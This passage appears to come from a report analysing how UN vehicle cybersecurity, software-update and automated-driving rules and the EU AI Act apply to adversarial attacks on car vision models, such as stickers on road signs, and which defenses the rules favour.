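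For each vehicle type, the carmaker must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, add proportionate protections and test whether they work. The approval authority also tests a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks, and must refuse approval if the carmaker's own testing was insufficient. The carmaker must manage risks from suppliers too, so it remains responsible for the weaknesses of a vision model it buys as a sealed component.

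It is uncertain whether a sticker on a road sign counts as a cybersecurity threat under these rules. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker does not touch any component. But the regulation defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a threat can exploit, and a vision model that misreads signs with stickers on them has such a weakness.

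An annex lists threats that every carmaker must consider, but it does not include adversarial examples. The closest entry is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The remedy given for this group of threats is to prevent and detect unauthorized access, which does not help when the attacker never touches the car. The remedy for false messages is to check that they are authentic, which does not work for a stop sign because it has no digital signature.

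The list is only a minimum, however. The carmaker must also assess "any other relevant risk" and find another protection where the listed one is not enough. Researchers have been publishing attacks on sign recognition since 2017, so a carmaker would struggle to argue that this risk is irrelevant. The rules may become clearer, because a UN working party has adopted a clarification of the regulation's scope and sent it for a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

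If attacks on vision models fall under Regulation 155, built-in robustness alone is probably not enough. The vehicle must have measures to detect and prevent attacks, and to provide data that investigators can analyze afterwards. A robust model prevents an attack when it reads an altered sign correctly, but it leaves no record of the attack. An attack detector can provide that record but may not help the car read the sign, so a carmaker would most easily meet both requirements by using a robust model and a detector together.

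Approval also brings duties that last until the final car of that type is off the road. The carmaker must monitor continually for new threats, including those to cars already registered, and deal with serious ones "within a reasonable timeframe". At least once a year, it must confirm to the authority that its protections still work. The authority can demand a remedy, and can withdraw the carmaker's certificate if the response is inadequate.

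Under these duties, evidence from robustness measurements can go out of date. About a year after DiffPure was published, a re-test found its accuracy under attack to be a third lower than first measured. A carmaker that had relied on the first figure would have had to reassess the defense and report the outcome. This is less likely to happen with adversarial training. A certificate is easier to reconfirm each year, as long as the threat has not changed.

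### Patching cars that are already on the road

A carmaker that finds a weakness will usually want to send out new software. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs such updates and requires carmakers to have a system for managing them. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, says updates are meant to keep vehicles safe, secure and compliant, and names ISO 24089 as the closest matching standard.

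*UNECE R156*, a guide by the software company itemis, explains that the carmaker must assess whether each update affects the vehicle's existing approval. If it does, the carmaker may need an extension of that approval. An identification number identifies which versions of approval-related software a car has. The same rules apply whether the car receives the update over the air or by cable in a workshop. Under Regulation 155, the carmaker must also notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance. The authority may accept the change or ask for more tests.

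Under these rules, an update's effects matter, not its size. Elytra's security patches are small, but they can change the model's output for any image, as the failed merger of five adapters showed. They may therefore need the same review as a retrained model.

The rules do not specify which tests a carmaker must repeat after changing a vision model. The table lists the minimum tests that would be reasonable to repeat after each kind of update.

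| Update | Effect on ordinary images | What the carmaker should test again |
|---|---|---|
| Attack detector | None unless it raises an alarm | False alarms, missed attacks and the fallback |
| Purifier | Can change any answer, because the base model receives a different image | The whole vision system, including its speed |
| Adapter or other further training | Can change any answer | The whole vision system |
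| New model trained from the start | Can change any answer | The whole vision system, and everything that depended on the old model's habits |

This weakens one of the usual arguments for added layers. A purifier leaves the base model unchanged, so earlier test results still apply to that model, but not to the full system that drives the car. A detector keeps more of those results valid because the car behaves exactly as before unless the detector raises an alarm. A detector is therefore a good first response to a new attack while engineers train and test a more robust model.

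GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) summarizes an April 2026 proposal for new, non-mandatory guidance on updates to registered vehicles. The guidance would cover how updates affect compliance, which documents are needed, and safeguards for over-the-air updates.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. The rules come in two documents with largely the same technical content. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries can build into their own laws. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, which lets countries that apply it recognize each other's approvals.

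Neither became binding on carmakers that day. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

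The Global Technical Regulation depends on individual countries to adopt it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each participating country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it, or give written notice that it cannot. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asked the public whether the draft conflicted with existing American standards. China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft but more detailed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

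The new rules make the safety case a legal requirement. Carmakers must use claims, arguments and evidence to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority or assessor reviews them, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The evidence comes from simulations, test tracks and public roads. The co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

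A vision model can fail where a careful human driver would not, for example by missing a stop sign because of a small sticker. A carmaker could reply that such stickers are rare and that its cars are safer overall because they never get tired or distracted. How far an authority would accept that reply may depend on how easy the attack is to repeat.

The rules require cybersecurity protection throughout a vehicle's life and follow the principles of Regulations 155 and 156, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. A proposed change to the reporting guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have carmakers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit (one of the small computers in a car). The previous wording covered only units that an attacker had already compromised.

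It is again doubtful whether this wording covers a sticker, since a sticker doesn't tamper with a computer. But carmakers must also report critical and significant occurrences on the road, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. They would probably have to report a crash caused by an altered sign, even if no one called it a cyberattack. The car must also store data about safety-relevant events. Investigators would need the camera image from before any purification, which may remove the evidence.

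### The EU AI Act

The clearest legal requirement on adversarial examples is in Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. High-risk AI systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that include adversarial examples or model evasion (inputs designed to make a model err), data poisoning (manipulating the training data) and model poisoning (tampering with pretrained components used in training).

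Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved cars. The act's Annex I divides EU product laws into two lists. High-risk AI in products covered by Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, must meet the act's requirements in full. The laws on vehicle approval and safety are in Section B, along with those on aircraft, ships and trains.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dated 8 July 2026, amended Article 2(2) so that "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply" to the products in Section B. The list does not include Article 15. Article 6(1) defines which AI systems in products are high-risk, Article 60a covers road tests and other real-world trials, and Articles 102 to 112 mostly amend other laws or contain final provisions. Three more articles, on supervised test programs, apply only once the law governing a product has incorporated the act's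 requirements for high-risk AI.

The act's requirements for high-risk AI are meant to apply to cars indirectly, through the vehicle laws. The European Commission must take them into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. According to the amendment's introduction, the laws in Section B will "in due course" include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15. These could be added to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles.

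Cars were in Section B of Annex I from the start, so the 2026 amendment did not exempt them. It moved the product law on machinery from Section A to Section B. It also set 2 August 2028 as the date when the main requirements begin to apply to high-risk AI in Annex I products, but those requirements don't apply directly to Section B. The Commission must write equivalent rules for machinery that apply by that date. The amendment sets no such deadline for cars.

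Under the new Article 60a, EU countries may allow carmakers to test high-risk AI in real-world conditions, to check whether it would meet Articles 8 to 15. Each country that does so must first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. Evidence on printed patches and moving vehicles is still scarce, and a carmaker could use such a trial to gather more.

### Whether the rules favor one kind of defense

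None of these rules specifically requires either protection added after training or robustness built in during training. The group that drafted the UN cybersecurity rules did not aim to specify technical solutions, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes the new rules on automated driving as technology-neutral and performance-based.

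Some of the wording fits protection added after training better than robustness built in during training. UNECE suggests in its table of protections that comparing data from different sources could reduce the risk from attacks that manipulate sensor data. A second sensor or a map can do this as an added layer. The duties to detect attacks and keep records also favor something outside the model. Article 15's duty to "prevent" attacks allows either kind of defense, but a model's weights cannot "respond to" an attack by themselves.

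Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has come closer to recommending a combination of both approaches. Three of its researchers, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, argued in 2020 that developers need several measures at different levels because adaptive attackers may get past any single published defense. In 2023, the BSI also co-signed international guidelines that call for security by design, meaning that developers consider attacks from the planning stage onward instead of adding protection at the end. The guidelines are advisory and do not rule out added layers of protection that are planned from the start.

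Regulation 155 sets no required level of robust accuracy and no maximum sticker size. Authorities must therefore decide what evidence is sufficient, and two of them could accept different evidence for the same model. To limit such differences, they must tell each other, through a secure database, what minimum performance they expect and how they check it.
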